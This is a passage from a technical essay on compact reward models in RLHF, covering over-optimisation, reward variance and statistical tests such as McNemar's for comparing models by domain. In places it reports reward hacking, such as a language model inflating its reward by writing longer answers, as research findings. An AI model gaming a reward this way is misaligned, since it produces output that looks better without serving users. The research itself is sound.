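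The last row is more worrying for anyone choosing a reward model from a ranking. Its three reward models had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at selection, but they improved the language model by at most 2.3 points. They were built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which descends from the same pretrained Llama model as Tulu and splits text into tokens the same way, so the "different lineage" means only that the two were trained differently after pretraining. Weakening the penalty for moving away from the starting model did not close the gap.

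A reward model with a small backbone necessarily differs more from an 8-billion-parameter language model than these three did. An adapter or a readout avoids this problem because the developer can build it on a frozen copy of the language model. This is a good reason to prefer an adapter for training, since adapters seem to lose little accuracy.

It is still unclear how much a mismatch between the backbones of the reward model and the trained model matters in general. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes language models with 8 and 14 billion parameters that NVIDIA trained with a 72-billion-parameter reward model. Their scores on the chat benchmark ArenaHard rose by 18 to 20 points despite the different backbones. The training algorithm may explain why these models improved when Llama Instruct had poor results. PPO trains an additional network, the critic, to predict the score of an unfinished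 answer, and developers often initialise it from the reward model. NVIDIA used GRPO, which has no critic and instead compares several answers to the same prompt. If the critic caused those poor results, small backbones would be safer with GRPO, but nobody seems to have tested this.

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, also found that the reward model affects selection and training differently. They compared reward models with 9 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the same data. The larger one helped in PPO, but the gains on reasoning tests were much smaller than with best-of-N selection.

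### Over-optimisation and reward-model size

If training goes on long enough, the language model starts to produce answers that the reward model overrates. The score keeps rising while the quality of the answers falls, which researchers call over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the classic measurements.

Human ratings would have been too expensive for this experiment, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each small reward model, using either PPO or best-of-N selection, and scored the results with the gold model.

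To measure the amount of optimisation, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero if the answers are as probable as they were at the start, and it grows as the probabilities change. For best-of-N it equals ln N − (N − 1) / N. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the improvement R in the gold score follows these fitted formulas:

best-of-N: R = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: R = d (α − β ln d)

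The coefficient α reflects how much optimisation helps, and β reflects how quickly that benefit wears off. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for every size of reward model, while β fell steadily as the reward model grew. In best-of-N sampling, both coefficients changed smoothly with size, and β again fell as size increased.

An example with invented coefficients illustrates the effect of a lower β. Let α be 1 for two reward models, and let β be 0.25 for the compact one and 0.20 for the full-scale one. With 16 answers, d is about 1.35, and the improvement is 0.90 for the compact model and 0.99 for the full-scale one. With 1,400 answers, d is about 2.5, and the improvement is 0.94 for the compact model and 1.25 for the full-scale one. The compact model's improvement peaks at 1.00 with about 150 answers, and adding more answers makes its choices worse. A compact model that looks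 almost as good at small N can therefore do much worse at large N.

More data may partly make up for a smaller reward model. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs withstand optimisation equally well, whatever combination of size and data produced that loss. They also found that the size of the language model being trained made little difference to when over-optimisation began. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a result consistent with this from an experiment with a weak judge. The share of newly credited answers that did not deserve credit started near 39% and rose by about 25 points during training, whether the language model had 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters.

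### What later experiments add

The 2022 results come from experiments with GPT-3 models and a simulated human. Later work confirms the general pattern but provides little evidence about the smallest current reward models.

*Helping or Herding?* (2023) reports training results for ensembles of reward models in three sizes, with a penalty on KL divergence that keeps the language model close to its starting point. The table gives the final helpfulness scores for ensembles that averaged their members' scores.

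| KL penalty | Base (smallest) | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.100 | 1.50 | 1.59 | 1.65 |
| 0.050 | 1.50 | 2.09 | 2.15 |
| 0.025 | 0.04 | 2.20 | 2.48 |

With a strong penalty, the reward model's size hardly mattered. As the penalty weakened, the larger reward models produced better results and the smallest one failed almost completely. A developer who tests a compact reward model only under a strong penalty could easily miss this failure.

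*Nemotron-Cascade* has the most useful comparison of newer models. It trained reward models from Qwen2.5 backbones with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters on the same preference data, then used each to train the same 7-billion-parameter language model. On RewardBench, the smallest reward model trailed the largest by 2.0 points in chat, 4.6 in chat hard, 3.4 in safety and 2.8 in reasoning.

When trained with the 7B reward model, the language model raised its reward scores by writing longer answers, and it lost a large part of its ArenaHard score once the evaluation corrected for style. Answer length stayed much more stable with the 72B reward model. The 7B model's weakness was barely visible in the RewardBench gaps, but RM-Bench's hard comparisons test for it directly.

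The language model trained with the 72B reward model also scored about 3% higher on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition math problems. That is a difference of about one problem, so it is weak evidence. The training prompts contained no mathematics, so any real difference must have come from how the reward models judged other subjects. For code, the text reports differences of less than 1%, but a figure caption describes noticeable losses with smaller reward models.

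Smaller reward models also gave noisier scores and needed measures such as a KL penalty and normalised scores to keep training stable. NVIDIA's later *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses an even larger judge, with 235 billion parameters, that reasons about two answers before scoring them. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), over-optimisation persists across training methods and model sizes, and retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slows it, but with diminishing returns.

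None of these experiments includes a current reward model below 7 billion parameters, so it is unknown how well the 0.6-billion-parameter Skywork model or Pan's encoders would withstand long training.

### Why accurate scores can still teach slowly

A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still be ineffective for training a language model. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces this to low variance in the reward model's scores across the answers the language model is likely to write.

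Suppose a language model is equally likely to write any of four answers to a prompt. Their true order, from best to worst, is A, B, C, D.

| Reward model | A | B | C | D | Pairs ranked correctly | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate but flat | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 6 of 6 | 0.0005 |
| Less accurate, more spread | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 5 of 6 | 0.085 |

In best-of-N selection, the first model is never worse. In training, however, the algorithm changes an answer's probability in proportion to how far its score is above or below the average. For A, that distance is 0.03 with the first model and 0.40 with the second. In a simple language model that stores one adjustable number per answer, a training step of size 1 raises the probability of A from 25% to 25.2% with the first reward model and to 27.6% with the second. Although the second reward model makes a mistake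 about B and C, training with it raises the probability of A much faster at this stage.

Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this. The time training needs to raise the average reward by a fixed amount has a lower bound proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the average variance at the start. Cutting the variance to an eighth doubles this bound, however accurate the reward model is.

Multiplying all scores by a constant larger than 1 also raises their variance, so reward models should be put on the same scale before their variances are compared. Even on a common scale, a reward model may separate good answers from terrible ones but give nearly equal scores to the answers that the language model actually writes. Some methods, including the one used by Hou and colleagues, divide the scores for each prompt by their standard deviation. In our example, this would remove the first model's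 disadvantage, but with a real reward model it would also magnify any noise in the small differences.

In the main experiment, a large reward model stood in for human judgement, and several smaller ones trained Pythia-2.8B, an older language model. An artificial reward model with perfect accuracy and a variance of 0.111 improved the answers much more slowly than less accurate ones. After one pass through the training prompts, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the true improvement, and a combination of variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94. These figures are only illustrative because the experiment used so few reward models, and one of them was built to demonstrate the effect.

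In the same experiment, a reward model trained only on UltraFeedback pairs ranked 76.2% of such pairs correctly, but only 58.7% of pairs written by the language model it was supposed to train. Another, trained only on that language model's answers, ranked 63.0% of the UltraFeedback pairs and 66.0% of the language model's pairs correctly. The first would score higher on a benchmark, even though the second is more accurate and has twice the variance on the answers that matter for training.

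High variance doesn't guarantee good results either. Razin and colleagues also tried four public reward models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on several language models, and none was best for all of them. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance throughout and produced the largest rise in its own scores, but it was too inaccurate for true quality to rise as much. No one seems to have measured whether compact reward models generally have lower variance than full-scale ones.

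### Which failures to worry about

When a reward model selects the response a user sees, a wrong choice reaches the user directly, so losses in factuality, mathematics and code matter most. For code, tests can often replace the reward model's judgement. Factual answers have no equally easy check, and reward models with small backbones are much less accurate than larger ones at judging them. A small gap in predicting which chat reply people prefer is easier to accept.

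Safety becomes more important as N grows. If 1% of a language model's answers are harmful and the answers are independent, a set of 16 has about a 15% chance of containing at least one harmful answer. A compact reward model that occasionally scores a harmful answer above a refusal then has many more chances to do so.

Reward model errors matter most in training when they always push in the same direction. Scattered mistakes partly cancel over many thousands of answers, which may be why Malik's nine matched reward models gave such similar results. But if a reward model consistently prefers longer answers, or refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous, the language model learns that preference. A gap in factuality can turn into this kind of error if the reward model relies on cues such as length instead, because the language model then learns to produce those cues rather than accurate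 answers.

A reward model's weakness in mathematics, code and precise instructions matters less in training if the developer checks these automatically. *Nemotron-Cascade* reports that leaving mathematics prompts in the RLHF stage lowered AIME 2025 results by 2% in early experiments. Even with the 72B reward model, RLHF lowered IFEval scores by 12 to 21 points. Further training with a program that checked whether answers followed the instructions raised the scores to between 81% and 90%. For some of the models, an answer that broke an instruction received no reward, and one that followed it received a fixed reward plus a bonus based on the reward model's score. A compact reward model used this way would only have to judge the quality of answers that had already passed the check.

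## Testing and reporting a gap in one domain

On JudgeBench, the Skywork-Reward-V2 model with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 backbone scores 72.9%, while the 4-billion-parameter one scores 69.5%, although both learned from the same data. In coding, the 1.7B model also leads the 0.6B one by 12 points. Both gaps amount to fewer than ten items. The 1.7B model gets nine more of the 350 items right than the 4B one: five in reasoning, two in mathematics and two in coding. Tan and colleagues included only 42 coding pairs, so the coding percentages that Liu and colleagues report correspond to 30 right choices for the 1.7B model and 25 for the 0.6B one.

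A developer choosing between such models needs to know whether a gap would reappear on other questions of the same kind. It takes five steps to find out:

1. Fix a matched comparison, and write down what it will test.
2. Run both models on the same items and save every score.
3. Test the gap in each domain.
4. Test whether the gap in one domain is larger than in another.
5. Read the items on which the models disagree, and test any explanation on new items.

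### Fixing the comparison

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. It advises evaluators to define what they want to measure before they run anything, and to check whether a benchmark is too easy, too small or likely to have leaked into training data. It also says evaluators should always grade every model the same way, but can vary the settings for producing outputs if the aim is to see the best each model can do.

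A matched comparison of reward models needs to use the same items and handle long texts the same way for both models. Learning rates can differ if both models get equal tuning on separate validation pairs.

The plan should name the domain of most interest and the smallest loss that would matter to a user. A developer who picks the domain after seeing the scores can nearly always find one with a gap.

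It also helps to test the procedure on a comparison with a known result. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test of its method for detecting changes in a model's behaviour, in which it compares two samples from the same model. The equivalent for reward models is to compare two training runs of the full-scale model that differ only in their random seed. If these runs show a large gap in one domain, a similar gap there between the compact and full-scale models is weak evidence that size caused it.

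### McNemar's test

McNemar's test, published in 1947, compares two models scored right or wrong on the same items. It uses only the items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, because the rest don't show which model is better.

RewardBench 2 has 160 items for precise instruction following. Malik and colleagues list the 8B Qwen3 Skywork model at 50.0% and the 4B one at 46.3%, which is 80 items against 74. They do not publish how often the two models disagree, so suppose that the 8B model alone is right on 18 items and the 4B model alone on 12:

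| | 4B right | 4B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 8B right | 62 | 18 |
| 8B wrong | 12 | 68 |

If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one, like the toss of a coin. With b disagreements favouring one model and c favouring the other, the test statistic is

z = (b − c) / sqrt(b + c) = (18 − 12) / sqrt(30) = 1.1

A value beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant at the usual 5% level. The value of 1.1 gives a p-value of 0.27, meaning that two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven about 27% of the time.

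This formula is an approximation and is unreliable when there are few disagreements. The exact version calculates the probability directly from coin tosses and gives 0.36 here. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses it to compare a Yiddish language model with Llama 3.1. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses a common correction, which subtracts 1 from the difference between b and c before squaring it. The correction also gives 0.36 here.

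The same six-item gap would be significant, with an exact p-value of 0.03, if the models disagreed on only six items and the 8B model was right on all six. If they disagreed on eight items and the 8B model was right on seven, the p-value would be 0.07. Two published accuracies are therefore not enough to tell whether a gap is significant.

Two models' total scores are sometimes enough to rule out a significant difference between them. The coding gap between the 0.6B and 1.7B models on JudgeBench is five items. Even if the 1.7B model were right on every item where the two disagreed, the exact p-value would be 0.06, so no pattern of answers could make this gap significant. The 1.7B model's nine-item lead over the 4B model would be significant only if they disagreed on at most 17 of the 350 items. Each gets about 30% of the items wrong, so they would have to make nearly all the same mistakes.

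A confidence interval is more useful than a p-value alone, because it shows how large the loss could be. For n items, the standard error of the gap is

SE = sqrt(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

In our example the paired standard error is 3.4 points, so the 95% interval for the gap runs from −2.9 to 10.4 points. Treating the two accuracies as independent would give a standard error of 5.6 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this reduction in noise "free" because it comes from analysing the same results differently.

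These intervals apply to a wider set of questions than the 160 in the benchmark. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 publication from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which covers only the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which covers all questions like them. A reward model that outputs a score normally gives the same score every time, so the gap on the 160 benchmark items is exactly six items. The gap on users' requests is uncertain, and the interval is valid for it only if those requests resemble the benchmark's.

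A judge that samples its reasoning can change its verdict from run to run, which adds noise. Miller recommends averaging several answers to each question. In his example with 198 questions, averaging ten answers per question instead of using one lowers the smallest difference a test can reliably detect from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

### How many items a test needs

A test's power is the probability that it finds a real gap of a given size. The usual target is 80%. If d is the share of items on which the models disagree and g is the gap, the required number of items is

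n = 7.85 × (d − g²) / g²

where 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, the values for a 5% significance level and 80% power. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, derives an equivalent formula. With 20% disagreement and a 5-point gap, n is 7.85 × 0.1975 / 0.0025, or about 620. No RewardBench 2 domain has that many. The table turns the formula around to show the smallest gap, in percentage points, that a test with 80% power can detect.

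| Domain | Items | 10% disagreement | 20% disagreement | 30% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench, coding | 42 | none | 17.7 | 21.7 |
| RewardBench 2, precise instruction following | 160 | 6.8 | 9.7 | 11.8 |
| RewardBench 2, mathematics | 183 | 6.4 | 9.1 | 11.1 |
| RewardBench 2, factuality | 475 | 4.0 | 5.7 | 7.0 |
| RewardBench 2, Focus | 495 | 4.0 | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| RewardBench, code | 984 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 4.9 |

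The first row is approximate because it involves few items. At 10% disagreement, the two models would differ on about four coding pairs, too few for any split to be significant.

A small gap is easier to detect when the two models rarely disagree. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) describes a 3.0-point effect between systems that rarely disagreed as more informative than a 3.5-point effect, on the same number of items, between systems that disagreed more often. A developer can estimate the disagreement rate before the test from a pilot or from two similar models.

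Relying on a power calculator can leave a paired test with too few items. In Kotawala's example, two models have accuracies of 65% and 60%, their results have a correlation of 0.30, and the paired test needs 1,028 items. Three common formulas or tools return a figure for unpaired tests, and a user who adjusts it for the correlation in the obvious way gets 515, about half the number needed.

A small test also exaggerates the gaps it does find. With 160 items and 20% disagreement, an observed gap has to be about 7 points to be significant. If the true gap is 4 points, every significant result in the right direction will overstate it by at least 3 points. This is a good reason to repeat the test on new items before acting on a surprising result.

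### Comparing the gaps in two domains

A claim that a compact model is weaker in factuality than in mathematics compares two gaps, and testing each one separately doesn't establish it. Suppose the gap is 8 points in one domain and 5 in the other, each with a standard error of 3. Only the first is significant, but the gaps differ by just 3 points, and that difference has a standard error of its own:

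SE of the difference = sqrt(SE₁² + SE₂²) = sqrt(3² + 3²) = 4.2

The data are therefore consistent with equal losses in both domains. The formula applies only when the domains have separate items. If they share prompts, as the easy and hard comparisons in RM-Bench do, the developer should first calculate the difference for each prompt.

Published accuracies are enough for a cautious version of this test. On RewardBench 2, the 0.6B Qwen3 Skywork model scores 21.6 points below the 8B model in factuality and 5.4 points below it in mathematics. If we treat the two models' results as independent, the standard errors of these gaps are 2.9 and 4.6 points. These are probably too large, since two models usually get many of the same items wrong. The gaps differ by 16.2 points with a standard error of 5.4 (z = 3.0), so the smaller model does lose more accuracy in factuality than in mathematics.

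The Llama models provide much weaker evidence. The 1B version scores 23.7 points below the 8B version in factuality and 18.0 points below it in mathematics. The difference between these gaps is 5.7 points, with a standard error of 5.5, so the true gaps could be equal.

The comparison also depends on the scale. In safety, the smaller Qwen3 model scores 84.4% and the larger one 94.0%, a gap of 9.6 points, less than half the gap in factuality. But the smaller model's error rate is 2.6 times the larger one's in safety (15.6% against 6.0%) and 2.1 times in factuality (41.8% against 20.2%). In log odds, the two losses are almost identical, at 1.06 and 1.04. Percentage points are better for telling users how many more wrong choices to expect, while log odds are fairer for judging which ability declined more, because they account for how close each score is to 100%. Researchers who rank domains should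 report whether the order holds on both scales.

NIST recommends analyzing benchmark results with generalized linear mixed models. These models normally work in log odds and can also estimate each question's difficulty. They often give narrower intervals than simple averages, but require more assumptions about the data.

Comparing the gaps in two domains takes far more data than measuring the gap in one. With 20% disagreement in both domains, detecting a 5-point difference between the gaps with 80% power takes about 1,240 items in each domain.

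### Testing many domains

Testing six domains at the 5% level gives a 26% chance of at least one false alarm if the models are equally good in all of them. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each domain needs a p-value below 0.0083. Holm's method gives the same protection and misses fewer real gaps. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 / 6, the next with 0.05 / 5 and so on, and stops at the first one that fails. If the three smallest p-values are 0.004, 0.0095 and 0.030, one gap is significant under Bonferroni and two are under Holm.

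Correcting for multiple comparisons can change the result. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) reports 720 McNemar tests of whether language models answer questions in 18 subjects differently when they adopt different personas. Five differences were significant, but only two remained significant after a Bonferroni correction.

Comparing every pair of five domains takes ten tests, so a Bonferroni correction raises the p-value for the Qwen3 models' difference between factuality and mathematics from 0.003 to 0.03. The difference is still significant at the 0.05 level, but one with an uncorrected p-value above 0.005 would not be.

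Correction also raises the number of items needed. With 20% disagreement, detecting a 5-point gap at the stricter threshold for six domains takes about 960 items per domain instead of 620. The developer can avoid this increase by naming one domain in advance as the main test and treating results in the others as leads to follow up.

Some domains have too few test items to rank systems. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark in twelve languages, has about 26 items per language. At a 1% significance level, with 25% disagreement, two systems would have to differ by 34 points for a test to detect the gap reliably, so *PolyRoute* doesn't rank systems by language.

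### Showing that nothing was lost

A non-significant gap is not evidence of "no loss", because a very small test would find no significant gap between almost any two models. To claim no loss, the developer needs an equivalence test like the one by Alderete and colleagues, in which the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap must lie inside a margin chosen in advance.

In the instruction-following example, the 90% interval runs from −1.9 to 9.4 points. With a margin of 2 points, the test shows neither a loss nor equivalence, so we can conclude only that 160 items are too few to tell.

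Showing that two models are equivalent takes more data than many developers may expect. If the models are truly equal and disagree on 20% of items, a test needs about 4,300 items, more than twice as many as in all of RewardBench 2, to have an 80% chance of placing the confidence interval for their difference within 2 points of zero. With a margin of 5 points, about 690 items are enough.

Users of a compact model usually care only about losses, so they can ignore the lower end of the interval for the loss. In reasoning, Pan's 400-million-parameter specialist scored 0.6 points higher than the 70-billion-parameter model. If the two disagreed on 12% of the mathematics pairs and 12% of the code pairs, the standard error would be about 1.0 point and the interval would run from −2.2 to 1.0. This would rule out a loss of more than 1 point, but only for pairs like those in RewardBench, in the two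 answer formats used. Some of the benchmark's mathematics pairs are also flawed, and a narrow interval doesn't correct for that.

A claim of "no loss" is also more convincing if the same test detects a known loss. The developer could train a weaker model, for instance on a tenth of the data, and check that the test shows it is worse.

### Training seeds and groups of items

The tests so far account for the choice of items, but not for chance in training. Two runs on the same data can differ because the random seed changes the initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the examples. In the encoder comparison by Alderete and colleagues, the standard deviation of scores between runs was 0.4 points for full training and 2.0 for LoRA at the original learning rates. They also cite a simulation study in which comparing one run per method produced a false improvement about one time in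 ten and missed three out of four real ones.

Whether this variation matters depends on the question. A developer choosing between two finished models can ignore it, because they will use one of those exact models. A researcher who claims that small backbones lose accuracy in factuality needs several training runs, because another run of the same small model might do better.

Suppose the choice of items contributes a standard error of 2.5 points to the gap, and each model's score varies across seeds with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With one run per model, the seeds contribute sqrt(1.5² + 1.5²), or 2.1 points, and the total standard error is 3.3. With five runs per model, the seeds contribute 0.9 points and the total falls to 2.7. Adding test items cannot reduce the seeds' contribution.

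Liu and colleagues trained reward models on three similar subsets of preference data, and the models' average benchmark scores differed by at most 0.6 points. This gives a rough idea of how much reward models vary. Scores in a single domain probably vary more, because averaging over benchmarks smooths out much of the variation.

Benchmarks that draw several comparisons from each prompt, such as RM-Bench and PPE, need another adjustment. The simplest method is to average the difference between the two models over each prompt's comparisons, then calculate the standard error from those averages. An alternative is to resample whole prompts many times and measure how much the gap varies.

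MGSM contains 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Miller found a standard error of 0.86 points when treating all 2,500 questions as independent, and 1.62 points when grouping the translations of each problem. Related questions can matter even when they don't share a prompt. Kotawala tested the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro. Even with the benchmark's 12,032 questions, four of the gaps were too small to detect with 80% power. That number rose to six when he allowed for similarities between questions on the same subject.

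Such mistakes seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites a 2026 finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. Free software can now do most of the statistical work. *evalci* (2026) describes a library that handles paired results, groups of related items and corrections for multiple tests.

### From disagreements to a named failure

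A significant gap shows that a compact model is worse in a domain, but not why. The explanation has to come from the items on which the models disagree. In our example, only the larger model is right on 18 of these items (losses), and only the smaller model is right on 12 (gains).

The gains matter because they show what disagreements look like when the smaller model is not at fault. A high share of long answers among the losses is a clue only if the share is lower among the gains. A reader should therefore label all 30 items without knowing which model was right on each, noting features such as the benchmark subset, the topic, the length of each answer, differences in formatting, and whether the text exceeded a model's length limit. Some items will have a wrong or doubtful benchmark label, and the reader should count these separately.

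Suppose 14 of the 30 disagreements involve counting, such as "use exactly 80 words". The smaller model is wrong on 11 of these and right on three. On the other 16 items it is wrong on seven and right on nine, so the whole gap seems to come from counting. The exact McNemar test for the counting items gives a p-value of 0.06. Even a much lower value would prove little, because the reader chose this group after seeing the results, and with enough possible groupings, one will nearly always show a large gap by chance.

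The explanation becomes a finding only if it holds on new prompts. If the original test had 50 counting prompts, the gap on them would be 16 points, with 28% disagreement. That is probably an overestimate, because the group was chosen for its large gap. Detecting a gap half that size, 8 points, requires about 340 new prompts. A program can check the answers, so labelling them costs little. The developer should also test a similar number of prompts with other constraints, to check whether counting is harder for the small model than following instructions in general.

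It also helps to check whether the same items are hard for other reward models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench* page offers results for 118 models and other test subjects on 2,733 of the benchmark's items. If a compact model fails mainly on items that most others get right, it has an unusual weakness, perhaps caused by its training data. If it fails mainly on items that are hard for nearly every model, it may just be weaker overall. Question writers' difficulty ratings are a poor substitute for these results. NIST found that such ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions in a graduate-level science test were for 22 language models.

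When there are too few errors to reveal a pattern, the developer can look for similar items. Liu and colleagues did this while building their training data. In each of eight rounds, they ran the current reward model on pairs that people had checked. For each pair, they retrieved others with similar prompts and descriptions from a large unchecked pool. Each description covered the type of task, how objective and controversial the choice was, and what a good answer should contain.

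If the reward model gave the correct answer a probability p of 0.5 or lower, the method retrieved eight similar pairs from the pool. Otherwise it retrieved 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, which is four pairs at p = 0.6 and one at p = 0.9. The pool therefore supplied more examples in areas where the model was wrong or unsure. Language models labelled the new pairs, using similar human-labelled pairs as a guide, and the next version of the reward model was trained on these new pairs.

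The same method can test a suspected weakness if the developer keeps the retrieved pairs out of training. After checking their labels, the developer runs both models on these pairs and on a random sample from the same domain. If the compact model falls further behind on the retrieved pairs than on the random sample, its errors come from a recognisable kind of request. If the gap is the same on both sets, the original errors were probably scattered. The main text of the Skywork paper doesn't identify the weaknesses its retrieval found.

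After researchers identify a specific failure, a rewriting test can help them find its cause, for example by changing an answer's length while keeping its errors.

### What a report should contain

The table lists the information a reader needs to check a claimed gap, and what the two main series of compact reward models provide.

| Information | TinyRM | Skywork-Reward-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of compactness | small encoders; some layers frozen; DoRA for reasoning | small decoders, 0.6 to 8 billion parameters |
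| Comparison model | 70B model with a different architecture and different data | larger backbones in the same series |
| Training data | sources and number of pairs | 26 million selected pairs, the same for every size |
| Answer format | both answers in one input, unlike the comparison model | each answer scored separately |
| Length limit | none in the main text; the backbone can process 8,192 tokens | 16K tokens in training |
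| Item counts by domain | none in the main text | none in the main text |
| Gap by domain, with interval | accuracies without intervals; both kinds of chat merged | accuracies by domain on two benchmarks, without intervals |
| Training seeds | no repeated runs in the main text | no repeated runs of the final models in the main text |
| Overlap check | reasoning data from a cleaned collection | removed training examples that overlapped with benchmark prompts |
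| Item-level outputs | none in the main text | none in the main text, but the models are public |

Pan leaves the analysis of failures to future work. With item-level outputs, others could begin that analysis by computing separate scores for the two kinds of chat and for mathematics and code.

The Skywork paper comes closer to a matched comparison, but it gives no margins of error for its gaps. Its figures also differ slightly from those of Malik and colleagues, who list the 8B Qwen3 model at 50.0% in precise instruction following, while Liu and colleagues list 49.1%. The lower figure equals 78.5 items out of 160, perhaps because a tie for the highest score earned half a point. Using it instead of 50.0% narrows the gap between the 8B and 4B models from about six items to four and a half.

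Publishing item-level outputs would resolve such discrepancies and let readers run any of the tests above. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* comes with the raw scores of all 19 models on every pair, so anyone can recompute its results without a graphics processor. Reward model developers should likewise publish each answer's score as well as whether the choice was right, so that readers can see how close each decision was and later adjust for length and formatting.

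The Skywork models are public, so anyone can run them on the benchmarks to produce these outputs and replace the assumed 18 and 12 disagreements with the real counts. Measuring the variation between seeds would take much more compute, because it requires training the models again.
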